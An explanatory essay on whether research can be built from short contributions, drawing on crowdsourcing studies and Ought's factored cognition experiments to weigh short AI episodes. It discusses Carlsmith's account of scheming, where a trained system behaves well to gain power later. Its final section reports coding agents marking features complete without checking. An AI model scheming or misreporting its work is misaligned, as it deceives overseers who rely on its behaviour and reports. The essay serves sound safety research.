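# Science built from short human contributions, and what it shows about research by short AI episodes

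## Short contributions, AI episodes and why the two are compared

Crowdsourced research is scientific work that many people do in small pieces, usually over the internet and often without meeting. Volunteers sort pictures of galaxies, paid workers label images for a few cents each, and mathematicians build large proofs partly out of small ones that strangers send in. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, follow such projects because they would like AI systems to do research in short, separate runs. They want to know how much research can be done that way.

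Short contributions differ a good deal in how much understanding they require. In Galaxy Zoo, a website that astronomers opened in 2007, a volunteer looks at a telescope image of a galaxy and clicks a button to record its shape, for instance whether it has spiral arms. This takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of what the astronomers hope to find out. A comment in the Polymath project can look almost as slight. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers started Polymath on his blog in January 2009 by inviting anyone to help find a simpler proof of a known theorem. According to the article *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, his ground rules asked for short comments containing a single idea or only the germ of one, and he discouraged comments that a writer would need paper to work out. A useful comment still required some grasp of the theorem and of the discussion so far.

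Both the click and the comment are contributions. A contribution is a piece of work, from a click to a proved lemma (a small result used in a larger proof), that one participant hands in without taking charge of the whole. Unlike the Polymath comment, the galaxy click is also a self-contained task, meaning one that a person can do well without knowing the larger problem it belongs to. Both projects also had coordinators, people who stay with a project throughout and set its tasks, standards and direction. Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition* reports that most tasks have been hard to do through distributed labour without a central organiser, and that projects such as Wikipedia often rely on a small group of dedicated volunteers and become hard to sustain if they leave.

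An episode is one bounded run of an AI system, from a given input to an output, and only what is in writing carries over to the next run. Similarly, when a person works on a project for ten minutes and then leaves, the project loses whatever that person understood unless it went into the shared record, meaning the notes, code, wiki or repository through which one contributor's work reaches the next. Gowers and Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about open science, described Polymath's blogs and wiki as the group's collective short-term memory (quoted in Open Access News, *More on the Polymath project*, 2009).

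### Why anyone would keep an AI research assistant to short episodes

When developers train an AI system, the system acts, some process scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Only consequences that occur before the adjustment can affect it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), gives the example of a system that earns reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. No adjustment reflects what happens in the eleventh minute, so training does not directly push the system to care about it. The system could still learn the goal of collecting coins for all time, because that goal may also earn high reward within ten minutes. Carlsmith calls this a beyond-episode goal.

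Such goals matter because they can motivate scheming, in which a trained system behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. The system may have reason to behave as its trainers want so that they leave its goal in place and eventually trust it with more power. A system whose goals end with the episode lacks this reason, because power gained afterwards would not serve them.

Carlsmith thinks that training on long episodes makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. Training on month-long tasks puts no direct pressure on a system to care about the following year, and he grants that the basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals applies as strongly to a month as to five minutes. His most concrete reason for worry is that a system trained on month-long tasks will be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so training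 has less to add before the system becomes a schemer. He also has an intuition, which he calls very hazy and does not know how to justify, that a system used to caring about a month or a year will more readily come to care about the indefinite future.

Short episodes do not remove the risk if the reward still depends on distant results, so keeping an assistant short-term means limiting what its reward depends on as well as how long it runs. Suppose a company wants a system that maximises its profit over the coming year. Waiting a year to score each attempt would take too long, so the developers might reward the system now for whatever looks likely to raise profit later. The system might only learn to please the raters. But if the method works as intended, the developers have deliberately given the system a beyond-episode goal. That goal may not be quite the one they meant, because raters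 who are guessing at the future cannot easily tell whether a plan that makes the company successful would also harm everyone else.

Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for any natural-seeming unit that developers call an episode and reward at the end. A game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot could be an intuitive episode. His "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which training directly penalises a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions, and it need not be the same as the intuitive episode.

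He cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent could each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, took the point. Some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, although the method was supposed to ignore reward on later days. A developer who stops every run after an hour has fixed the length of the intuitive episode, but still has to examine the training process to learn the length of the other.

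### Whether short episodes are enough for safety research

Carlsmith expects strong pressure to build systems with long-range goals, since customers want things like a year's profit, but he thinks AI safety research often doesn't need them. He suggests that systems with short-term goals could write research papers under fairly quick supervision by people and other AI systems, run brief experiments, check a codebase for bugs, and try to break into or mislead other systems to test their defences. He leaves open whether people can score such work reliably enough to train for it. The people in charge would also have to consider distant side effects themselves.

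Sceptics reply that some of the work may be both long-range and beyond human ability, so only a very powerful system pursuing a long-range goal could do it. Carlsmith has in mind Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the danger of advanced AI. He gives the concern some weight, but less than they do, because he thinks they overlook the difference between producing a good idea and recognising one.

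Carlsmith's example is a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI system proposes a plan and then, as events unfold, one next step at a time. It aims only at the reward for each proposal, and it is not powerful enough to seize control of the reward. If the person can recognise good next steps, the system earns the most reward by proposing them, and a year of good steps may lead to the billion. The person could not have achieved this long-range outcome alone, yet the system never aimed at anything later than its next reward. Carlsmith remarks that it may be best to think of such an assistant as a succession of distinct agents, each working over a very short time. Seen that way, it looks rather like a chain of human contributors with a coordinator who chooses among their suggestions.

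Much depends on whether the person can recognise a good plan. If the system can persuade them to reward a bad one, they get a plan that looks good but fails. Carlsmith points out that this is still different from a plan for an AI takeover. It would be harmful enough in research, where a convincing wrong result can misdirect later work.

He lists four reasons for which someone might accept his argument and remain pessimistic:

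- The long-range tasks that safety requires may be so hard that people cannot even check proposals for them. Yudkowsky's favoured example is building steerable nanotechnology.
- Developers may be unable to produce systems with only short-term goals, because they lack the necessary control over what goals a system ends up with.
- It may be fairly easy to turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-range one. Carlsmith says he shares this worry.
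- Work by short-horizon systems, even if feasible, may not be competitive with simply training long-horizon systems.

Carlsmith considers all of these fair. He maintains that short-horizon systems can in some cases achieve superhuman long-range results more safely than a system with its own long-range goal, but he thinks developers might well train the more dangerous kind anyway.

Human projects can provide evidence on only part of this dispute. They can show how well people check work they could not have done themselves, and how much effort a project loses when its contributors come and go, but not what goals an AI system acquires in training. A volunteer who spends ten minutes on a problem is no more or less trustworthy than one who spends a year, so even a perfect record for short contributions would not be evidence for or against Carlsmith's claim about episode length.

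### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, was already studying the practical side of the matter in 2018. Its factored cognition hypothesis holds that people or machines can do complex thinking by dividing it into self-contained subtasks. *Factored Cognition*, the project's web page, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer comes back at once. If each copy can call on 100 more, the second layer alone can have 10,000 workers, none of whom works for more than 15 minutes. The question is what such an arrangement could and could not do.

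Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought, described in a talk how to try this with real people (Ought, 2018). Each participant gets a workspace with one question in it and may answer the question, make notes or ask sub-questions, which go to other participants in their own workspaces. Participants see only their question and the answers to its sub-questions. Each workspace has a limit of about 15 minutes, so nobody can build up unrecorded understanding over the course of the project.

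Multiplication fits this scheme easily because the rules of arithmetic already break a large product into smaller ones. In fact, the scheme can carry out any algorithm, so Stuhlmüller concluded that it would fail only if many short tasks could not come up with the right procedure in the first place. He thought the hardest cases would be problems for which people normally learn new concepts over an extended period, such as an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters brings ideas and habits to the exercise. A crowd of people with 15 minutes each would need all of that in explicit written form, and Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear to him how to provide it.

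Ought's motive was different from Carlsmith's. Ought wanted to train AI systems to reason as people do, and the only concrete way it knew was to record people reasoning in small explicit steps. It also hoped that a system would be easier to trust if people would endorse its every step. Ought's primer on factored cognition (2022) applies the same idea to language models, where dividing a task makes the model's reasoning explicit and so easier to supervise. But Ought's approach and Carlsmith's both depend on research passing in written form through many short runs.

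In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company that needs images labelled can post the job on a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers do small tasks for pay. The company's staff decide how to split up the job and put the answers together. In factored cognition, the splitting and joining are short tasks too. One participant may do nothing but choose an approach, which another then carries out.

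Factored cognition also differs from normal teamwork, in which everyone knows the problem. Someone with a self-contained part of a hard physics problem doesn't even need to know that the problem involves physics, as Goldhaber and Evans (2020) explain in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, an account of an experiment in which programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each.

### Four kinds of human project

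The human evidence comes from four kinds of project, which differ in the size of a contribution and in the acceptance test. The acceptance test is the rule, score, proof checker or reviewer that determines whether a contribution enters the result. In machine-checked mathematics, this test is mostly a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

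| Kind of project | Typical contribution | What decides acceptance | Who coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid microtasks, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk | A label, a judgement or a short piece of text; seconds to minutes | The requester's approval, often after a comparison of several workers' answers | The requester, who writes the tasks and pays for them |
| Citizen science, as in Galaxy Zoo | One classification or observation, usually seconds to minutes; longer in puzzle games | Agreement among volunteers, checks by scientists or, in puzzle games, a computed score | The scientists who run the project |
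| Machine-checked mathematics, as in the Equational Theories Project | A formal proof of one statement, from a few lines to a substantial lemma | The proof assistant, with people to check that the formal statement is the intended one | Mathematicians who lay out the plan and maintain the repository |
| Open online discussion, as in Polymath | A comment with one idea | The judgement of other participants, who take the idea up or drop it | The host of the discussion and a few regular participants |

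These projects do not all test the factored cognition hypothesis. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* recounts that Gowers set Polymath apart from the usual online collaboration, in which each scientist does a small part of a larger project. He wanted to try a problem that does not naturally split into a vast number of subtasks. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes Gowers's examples of problems that do lend themselves to huge collaborations, among them the search for a new largest prime on thousands of idle computers. If Polymath worked, it would be evidence that short contributions can add up when everyone can see the whole problem, but it would be little evidence about contributors who see only their own part.

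An AI episode can be of either sort, depending on how much of the shared record it receives and can absorb before its time runs out. The question for the human projects is which parts of research can be split into short contributions and which needed someone who stayed with the project.

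## Dividing a research problem into short tasks

How well a problem divides depends mostly on what each piece requires from the others. Some problems consist of many similar items, like the images in Galaxy Zoo, where a volunteer could classify any image without waiting for other classifications. A mistake about one galaxy doesn't affect the rest of the catalogue. If each classification is right 95% of the time, about 95% of the catalogue will be right, whether it has a hundred galaxies or a million.

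Other problems have a single target and a way of scoring attempts at it. Suppose a delivery company wants a short route through 500 towns. Anyone can propose a route, a computer adds up the distances, and the company keeps the best. Most attempts can fail, because the company needs only one good route. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of beating the current record, fifty attempts have a 92% chance of beating it at least once.

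In a dependent sequence, each step starts from the result of the step before. A chemist who wants to know why a reaction fails may test for an impurity, and she can't choose the next test until she has the result. Nobody can begin the tenth step until the first is finished, however many people are free to help. A mistake in one step also affects the steps after it. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the final result is right only about 60% of the time.

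Dependent sequences differ in how much information each step needs from the one before. If it is a single number, a stranger can pick up the work at once. If it is a sense of which approaches are hopeless and which are worth another try, the stranger needs a long explanation, and the person who stopped may not know how to write one. Most research projects contain all three shapes at some stage, so the coordinator's difficulty is usually finding the parts that are easy to divide.

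### The cost of splitting

Suppose a job takes an amount of work W, and a coordinator cuts it into n pieces for n different people. Each person needs a briefing that takes time b. Each time someone joins two pieces, that takes time j, and turning n pieces into one result takes n − 1 joins. The total labour is

W + nb + (n − 1)j.

A laboratory might want the same measurement from several hundred published papers. If reading them takes 600 minutes, briefing each person takes 15, and reconciling two partial tables takes 5, one person finishes in 615 minutes. Ten people need ten briefings and nine reconciliations, so their total labour is 600 + 150 + 45 = 795 minutes, or 29% more. But they can read at the same time. After 15 minutes of briefing and 60 of reading, one of them spends 45 minutes joining the tables, and the laboratory has its answer in two hours instead of more than ten.

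| People | Total labour (minutes) | Time until the result is ready (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 615 |
| 5 | 695 | 155 |
| 10 | 795 | 120 |
| 20 | 995 | 140 |
| 40 | 1,395 | 225 |

Beyond about eleven people, each extra reader adds more joining time than they save in reading time. If one person does all the joins, the fastest number of pieces is roughly the square root of W/j, here √120. Several people could join pairs of tables at once, which would shorten the wait, but the total labour would stay the same.

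If each of the ten pieces depended on the one before it, nobody could work in parallel. The result would take the full 795 minutes, three hours longer than one person working alone, and the only gain would be that no single person had to work for ten hours.

The length of the briefing matters even more when contributions have a hard time limit. Under Ought's 15-minute limit, a 10-minute briefing leaves 5 minutes for the work, so a 600-minute job needs 120 people and 1,800 minutes of labour, not counting the time to combine their contributions. With a 14-minute briefing, it needs 600 people and 9,000 minutes. If the briefing takes all 15 minutes, adding people doesn't help.

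This rough formula leaves out waiting and checking. It also counts a full briefing for every piece, even when one person does several similar pieces in a row, which probably overstates the briefing needed for simple work. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found that people finished simple writing microtasks (small units of work designed to stand alone) faster when they had just done another of the same type.

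### Splitting a task for one person

Splitting a task can also change the quality of the work, even if the same person does all the pieces. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) compared whole and split versions of three tasks with 110 paid online participants. Some added up ten prices on a receipt, and in the split version they saw one price at a time and typed a running total. Others sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each line held, and in the split version they compared two lines at a time. The rest transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook, which the split version divided into five short clips. Each participant did one kind of task four times, whole and split, with and without interruptions.

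Participants made fewer mistakes with the split versions of all three tasks. Under Cheng and colleagues' statistical model, the chance of a wrong total on an uninterrupted receipt fell from about 10% to about 5%. On average, 77% of participants preferred the split versions. The receipts and the sorting took longer when split, though it is unclear by how much. For receipts, which took about 55 seconds whole, the paper's text gives a delay of about 42 seconds, while the statistical model gives 18.9. Transcription took about as long either way, perhaps because people who had the whole clip were already stopping it every few seconds.

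The interruptions were small sums that popped up eight times, about ten seconds apart, and blocked the screen until the participant solved them. They seemed to slow people down on the whole tasks and hardly at all on the split ones, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10). The clearest effect was on the whole receipt, where interruptions slowed people down significantly. They had no detectable effect on the number of errors.

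Adding up a receipt divides well into short tasks even though each addition depends on the one before, because each step needs only the total so far. Typing out that total at every step is extra work, but it means people don't have to hold the number in their heads, which Cheng and colleagues suggest is one reason for the better accuracy. We can learn little from the experiment about tasks where the state of the work is harder to write down. Its tasks had clear right answers, someone had already worked out how to split them, and nobody had to take over from a stranger.

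### Soylent: finding, fixing and verifying

Editing prose has no single right answer, and a paragraph has no obvious places to divide it. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) presents a word processor add-in that sends editing tasks to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A writer can select a passage and have the workers shorten it, proofread it, or follow a request the writer types.

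Simply asking a worker to edit the paragraph did not work well. As a rule of thumb, the researchers estimated that about 30% of what workers hand in on open-ended tasks is poor. One worker, given an error-filled student paragraph about *Of Mice and Men*, corrected only the one misspelling that a web browser would have underlined. Another, asked to reword a phrase, put in ten synonyms in a row. Others introduced new mistakes, such as calling the novel a film. The researchers called workers who did too little Lazy Turkers and those who did too much Eager Beavers, and thought both were trying to show that they had done the job.

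Their remedy, Find-Fix-Verify, splits editing into three stages with different workers:

1. In the Find stage, about ten workers each mark at least one phrase that needs attention. The system keeps the passages that at least a fifth of them marked.
2. In the Fix stage, three to five workers rewrite each of those passages. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the sentences that contain the passage.
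3. In the Verify stage, three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody who wrote a rewrite for the paragraph can vote on it.

Separating Find from Fix stops lazy workers from choosing the easiest error, since someone else chooses the error for them. It also helps with integration, the joining of accepted contributions into one coherent result. If each worker had edited the whole paragraph, the program could not easily have identified which edits addressed the same problem.

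Bernstein and colleagues tried the shortening tool on five texts of one to seven paragraphs. The shortest versions were 78% to 90% of the original length. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. Adding up the three stages, it took a median of about two minutes of work and about 18 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The Verify stage removed 19 of these, along with 15 grammatical ones.

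The proofreading tool did better. It found 33 of the 49 errors in five texts and fixed 29 of those, although 28 of the 62 corrections that workers proposed were ungrammatical. Microsoft Word's grammar checker found 15. The researchers concluded that workers are much better at checking than at writing. The proofreading result gives some support to Carlsmith's argument that people may recognise good ideas they could not have produced. The shortening result gives less, since the checkers there let through nearly half of the bad sentences. In both cases, though, the checkers were judging ordinary English, which they could have written themselves.

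Soylent made mistakes where the pieces depended on each other. In one technical text, two workers shortened different passages of the same paragraph. One cut a remark in parentheses and the other cut the main phrase, and neither could foresee that the cuts would clash. When workers voted to delete a passage, nobody was assigned to fix the remaining text, so deletions often left wrong capitals or punctuation. Workers also couldn't tell the document's purpose from a single paragraph, so some removed phrases like "In this paper we argue that", which are wordy but belong in the introduction to an academic article.

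The tool for writers' own requests shows how much the results depend on the instructions. Ten students and administrators and one of the researchers wrote instructions for jobs such as changing a story into the present tense. On average, 88% of the workers understood what the writer wanted and tried to do it, but only about 71% of the results were free of mistakes. Misunderstandings typically arose when a request had two parts. For example, when asked to find a picture and show that its licence allowed reuse, some workers only found the picture.

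### CrowdForge: letting workers draw up the plan

Soylent's designers fixed every stage in advance. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge, presented in 2011, for larger jobs whose pieces are unknown at the start. Its partition tasks split one problem into many, its map tasks each handle one small unit of work, and its reduce tasks combine many results into one. The scheme borrows from MapReduce, a method for spreading a calculation over many computers, but in CrowdForge a worker can decide how to split the problem.

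The researchers used it to produce five encyclopaedia-style articles about New York City. One worker wrote an outline, for example with headings for history and getting around. For each heading, several workers each submitted one fact and a link to its source. Another worker turned the facts under a heading into a paragraph, and the program put the paragraphs one after another. No worker had to both research and write a paragraph, which the researchers thought was too much to ask at these rates of pay. An article took 36 tasks on average and cost $3.26.

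For comparison, eight workers each wrote a whole article alone for $3.05. Their articles averaged 393 words, while the group articles averaged 658. Fifteen other workers rated each article on a five-point scale for its facts, language, structure and general appeal. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, a borderline significant difference (p = .05), and an entry from the Simple English Wikipedia scored 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality. The workers wrote only thirteen articles, all about one much-described city, and anonymous raters on a crowd platform may not notice factual errors.

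The paragraphs of such an article hardly depend on one another, so the program could join them with almost no extra work. But every later task depended on the outline, and the one bad outline among the five spoiled much of the work that followed. The researchers then tested a way to fix this, using another subject, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Twenty workers each wrote an outline, and twenty others each combined three of these into a new one without adding anything. In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose the merged outline 61% of the time.

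In another trial the crowd produced a table comparing cars for a family, in 54 tasks and for $3.70. No single worker would complete such a table, even for more money than the whole group earned. When people will give only a few minutes each, a job may get done only if it is split, and the formula for total labour does not capture this.

The closest CrowdForge came to research was an attempt to turn a paper from the journal *Science* into a newspaper story. The paper reported an experiment on how social influence makes songs popular. Reading it all was too much for one worker, but a worker who saw only part of it might miss the point. The researchers and two professional journalists worked out what a science story needs, such as an opening sentence and an account of what the scientists did, and tried several ways of getting each part. When they gave workers the whole paper and asked for its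 most important finding, the task was too large. Workers did better with only the abstract and a sample opening from another story. The process took 31 kinds of subtask and 262 worker judgements, and cost about $100.

Four people with relevant knowledge, including a journalist and the first author of the *Science* paper, rated the results on a seven-point scale. Opening sentences scored between 1.25 and 6.25, and the accounts of the research between 1.8 and 4.4. None of the results mentioned one of the paper's important findings, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular, although the paper's author said that many professional reporters had missed it too. To summarize an experiment, someone still had to read and understand all of it, and the researchers expected the method to do worse with longer experiments. Each worker contributed only a few minutes, but the method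 also depended on long preparation by people who understood both the paper and the form of a news story.

Software is harder to divide than an article because a change in one function can break every function that uses it. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveys 107 papers on crowd workflows and similar arrangements of AI systems. It places microtask programming, where a crowd writes software through small tasks, among the designs that change while the work is under way. Workers can add tasks to a shared to-do list, choose which to take, and correct earlier work at any point. This lets the crowd respond to dependencies as they appear, but it takes more effort to oversee, and having crowds plan their own work creates other difficulties.

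### The same designs with language models

A chain is a series of calls to a language model, a program trained to produce text, in which the output of one call becomes part of the input to another. Each call is a very short episode. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt three crowd workflows as chains, replacing the workers with gpt-3.5-turbo: Cascade, which sorts a list of items into a tree of categories; Soylent's text shortening; and Mechanical Novel, in which a crowd writes and revises a short story. They compared each chain with a single prompt asking the same model to do the whole job.

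| Workflow | Average calls in the chain | Average time for the chain | Average time for a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 18,898 | 44 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Soylent | 127 | 105 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Mechanical Novel | 2,398 | 24 minutes | 22 seconds |

The chains were far faster than the crowds whose times were reported. The original Soylent took 44 to 489 minutes per text, largely because it had to wait for people, and Cascade's crowd took 43 hours for three lists. But all three chains cost much more than a single prompt, and the benefit of the extra calls varied with the structure of the task.

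Sorting a list into categories resembles the case of many similar items, and dividing that task made the results more complete. The lists held 67 to 100 nouns. About 84% of the 129 category trees made with a single prompt left out some items, and together the trees contained 51 invented items. The Cascade chain neither left out nor invented any, because the program supplied every item and the model only had to categorise it. The two methods made similar numbers of mistakes on the items and categories that both produced.

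The parts of a short story must fit together. Two hundred paid raters compared the chain's stories with the single-prompt stories. They preferred the chain's for originality (137 to 63) and overall (112 to 88), but slightly preferred the single-prompt stories for plot and coherence, with a nearly even vote on coherence (103 to 97). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also read the stories without knowing which method had produced them, and found faults one would expect from divided work. Three of the chain's stories revealed the same information more than once, and another used "she" for two characters in a confusing way. The chain revised one scene at a time and worked from a summary, because the whole story would not fit within the model's input limit.

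For shortening, the comparison included a single prompt that told the model to go through Find, Fix and Verify. This took 44 seconds, compared with 105 for the chain, but the results were somewhat worse and the chain was better at hitting a requested length. So part of the benefit came from prescribing the steps, and a smaller part from running them as separate calls. The chain also had the old integration problem, leaving abrupt transitions where it had edited neighbouring passages separately.

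The general approach carried over from people to models, but the details often had to change. The model needed smaller tasks than the workers had. Cascade's workers could suggest categories for eight items at a time, but the model tended to lump them together, so each call handled one item. Soylent's Fix stage had to be split into separate prompts for editing, merging and deleting.

Repeating a task was also less useful with a model. Different workers given the same task naturally vary in their answers, whereas repeated calls to one model tended to produce very similar suggestions. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues listed earlier story suggestions in the prompt as things to avoid, the model seemed, if anything, more likely to repeat them. Separate checking calls worked better, but they discarded nearly half the suggestions.

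Checking was also a weak point. The studies they survey disagree on whether a model can reliably judge its own answers, and some find that models tend to stick with earlier output even when it is wrong. The team therefore used ordinary code for checks wherever it could. In the Soylent chain, code confirmed that the phrase to be replaced occurred in the text, that the replacement was shorter, and that no quotation had changed. Code could not determine whether a rewrite had altered the meaning of a sentence, and the model also had difficulty with this. This is a serious gap for a divided research task, because a slight change in meaning at one step may carry through to every later step.

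These figures come from a 2023 model with a short input limit, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expected stronger models to need less splitting. A model that can read a whole story no longer needs the summary that caused some of the plot trouble. Better models reduce the formula's n, the number of pieces a job requires, and longer inputs allow a fuller briefing for each piece, but every new call still has to process its share of the context again.

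## Passing unfinished work to the next contributor

When a job is too long for one person's turn and its steps depend on each other, someone has to take over work that another person left unfinished. In this handover, the newcomer reads the shared record to work out how far earlier contributors got, and then adds to their work.

### Ought's relay experiment

From September to November 2018, Ought tried this with strangers. Volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short computer program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of the previous work, took over the notes and the code. A chain of players ended when someone computed the right answer,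 which the website could check automatically.

In the relay, 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. This low success rate is weaker evidence against the relay than it seems, because the average problem received 72 minutes of work, which is within the 20 to 90 minutes that one of these players would have needed alone. An earlier count by Ought gives 281 turns, or about seven per problem. Ought adds that some of the players could not have solved these problems alone.

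The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person on this kind of problem. They had not compared the two rigorously, and players might have improved with practice. Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, later wrote that it did little to settle the factored cognition hypothesis, because he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were at fault.

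In one chain, on a problem called Prize Strings, three players built quickly on each other's work and got the answer. On A Scoop of Blancmange, thirteen turns produced an answer that was off by one hundred-millionth and so counted as wrong. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players. Their program had to keep track of which digits a number contained, and one line failed to mark the first digit as present. The players made a lot of progress on the rest, but the faulty line was still there when the last of them stopped, after nearly seven hours of combined work. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and a fairly long program within ten minutes.

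One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases this player needed the whole ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. Turns went best when the notes contained a definite next step. On one prime number problem, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

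To make the notes easier to use, players put labels in square brackets and struck out dead ends, so that a newcomer could see what to skip. They also kept task lists, wrote tests for parts of the program, and sometimes spent a whole turn cleaning up the document. The group did best when each player left the next one in a better position instead of trying to get as far as possible, and Ought observed that players usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this.

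### How reading time stalls a chain

In a relay, each contributor reads the record instead of being briefed by a coordinator, and this reading takes longer as the record grows. If a turn lasts L and reading takes r, L − r is left for useful work, and the chain stalls when r reaches L.

Suppose turns last 10 minutes, the first player needs 3 minutes to read the problem, and each turn adds notes that take every later player half a minute to read. The first player has 7 minutes left to work, the eighth has 3.5 and the fifteenth has none. The 15 players do 52.5 minutes of useful work in 150 minutes. A problem that needs 60 minutes of useful work would stay unsolved however many people joined, although one person could finish it in 63 minutes.

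In general, if reading time starts at r₀ and grows by g per turn, the whole chain can do about

(L − r₀)(L − r₀ + g) / 2g

minutes of useful work before it stalls. Because L − r₀ appears twice, longer turns help more than one might expect. With 20-minute turns, the same chain could do 297.5 useful minutes. Even if each player then left twice as many notes, it could do 153.

A tidying turn slows the growth of r. One player rewrites the notes instead of adding to the solution, so that the next player can again read them in 3 minutes. If the eighth player does this, reading the notes takes 6.5 minutes and leaves 3.5 minutes for rewriting them.

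| After turn | Useful minutes so far, no tidying | Useful minutes so far, turn 8 spent tidying |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 8 | 42 | 38.5 |
| 9 | 45 | 45.5 |
| 12 | 51 | 63.5 |
| 15 | 52.5 | 77 |

By the end of the next turn, the chain has made up the time spent on the tidying turn. If players tidy regularly, the chain need not stall at all. With these numbers it does best with a tidying turn after every four or five working turns, and half of all the time is then useful. Someone has to tidy early enough, though, because the fourteenth player in an untidied chain would have only half a minute left for rewriting.

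Ought didn't measure reading times, so the numbers here are illustrative. The model also assumes that tidying loses nothing and always brings reading time back to 3 minutes. In a real project, results pile up and even a well-kept summary gets longer, so tidying may only postpone the stall. Polymath's wiki summaries served a similar purpose for a much larger discussion.

A clear next step, unlike tidying, lets a newcomer ignore most of the record. The newcomer may only have to write a primality test, for example, but someone must first have understood the problem well enough to know the test was needed.

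### Contributors who see only a subtask

Ought built another program, Mosaic, to avoid the long record. It implemented the scheme Stuhlmüller had described, in which questions and subquestions form a tree and each participant sees only a small part of it.

In late 2018, seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each turn. Ought reports that questions one person can answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The organisers thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time, but that the time limit made them frantic. They came to prefer limiting how much text a participant could read and write, for example to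 400 characters for each.

In March 2019 Ought also changed the task, because splitting up any interesting question had required enormous trees of sub-questions, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new set-up. A judge must decide what a music review says about an album, but can read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who can read the whole review propose different answers, and one of them is trying to mislead the judge. The judge may ask up to six follow-up questions, each of which goes to a new judge who must again choose between an honest and a dishonest answer.

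These trees also grew too large. If every judge asked all six questions, three layers would contain 258 questions (6 + 36 + 216). In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, and after more than two months the first judge still had no answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest. At the end of that stage, Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It had also expected participants to discover good strategies by playing, but many of their strategies suited only this game and these reviews. Ought decided that a few people would have to concentrate on strategy, so the process was again designed by people who stayed with the project.

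In a smaller experiment by Ought (2020), experts read a film review and made a claim about it, supported by subclaims and short quotations. Other experts picked quotations against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Combining judgements of all the steps gave the right answer for 34 of 49 claims, rejecting 24 of the 25 false ones but accepting only 10 of the 24 true ones. However, the researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, and another plausible rule got only 55% right.

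One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as someone who read the whole page could tell from details such as one of them having finished college. But the evidence was spread over the review and hard to fit into a quotation of about 200 characters. Mosaic kept reading time low by limiting what each person could see, which led judges to make mistakes like this one.

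### Written memory between AI sessions

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a series of actions, such as writing and running code. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, developers can start a new session, but the model begins it with no memory of the last one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared handing over unfinished work to engineers working in shifts. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes how it dealt with the problem on large programming jobs. A harness is the software around a model that starts its sessions and gives it tools and files. The first session turns a short request, such as a copy of a well-known messaging program, into a list of features, often more than 200, each marked for whether it has passed its tests.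 It also sets up a progress file and a code repository. Each later session reads these files, then works on the next piece. According to an account of a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer conference, the team stored the feature list as structured data because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text.

This design was a response to earlier failures. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* reports that without it, agents left features unfinished, repeated earlier work or ended the project too soon. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, an outside developer's summary, adds that agents often marked features as complete without checking that the whole program worked. A human reading the progress file would have been misled in the same way, so the test marks matter as much as the notes.

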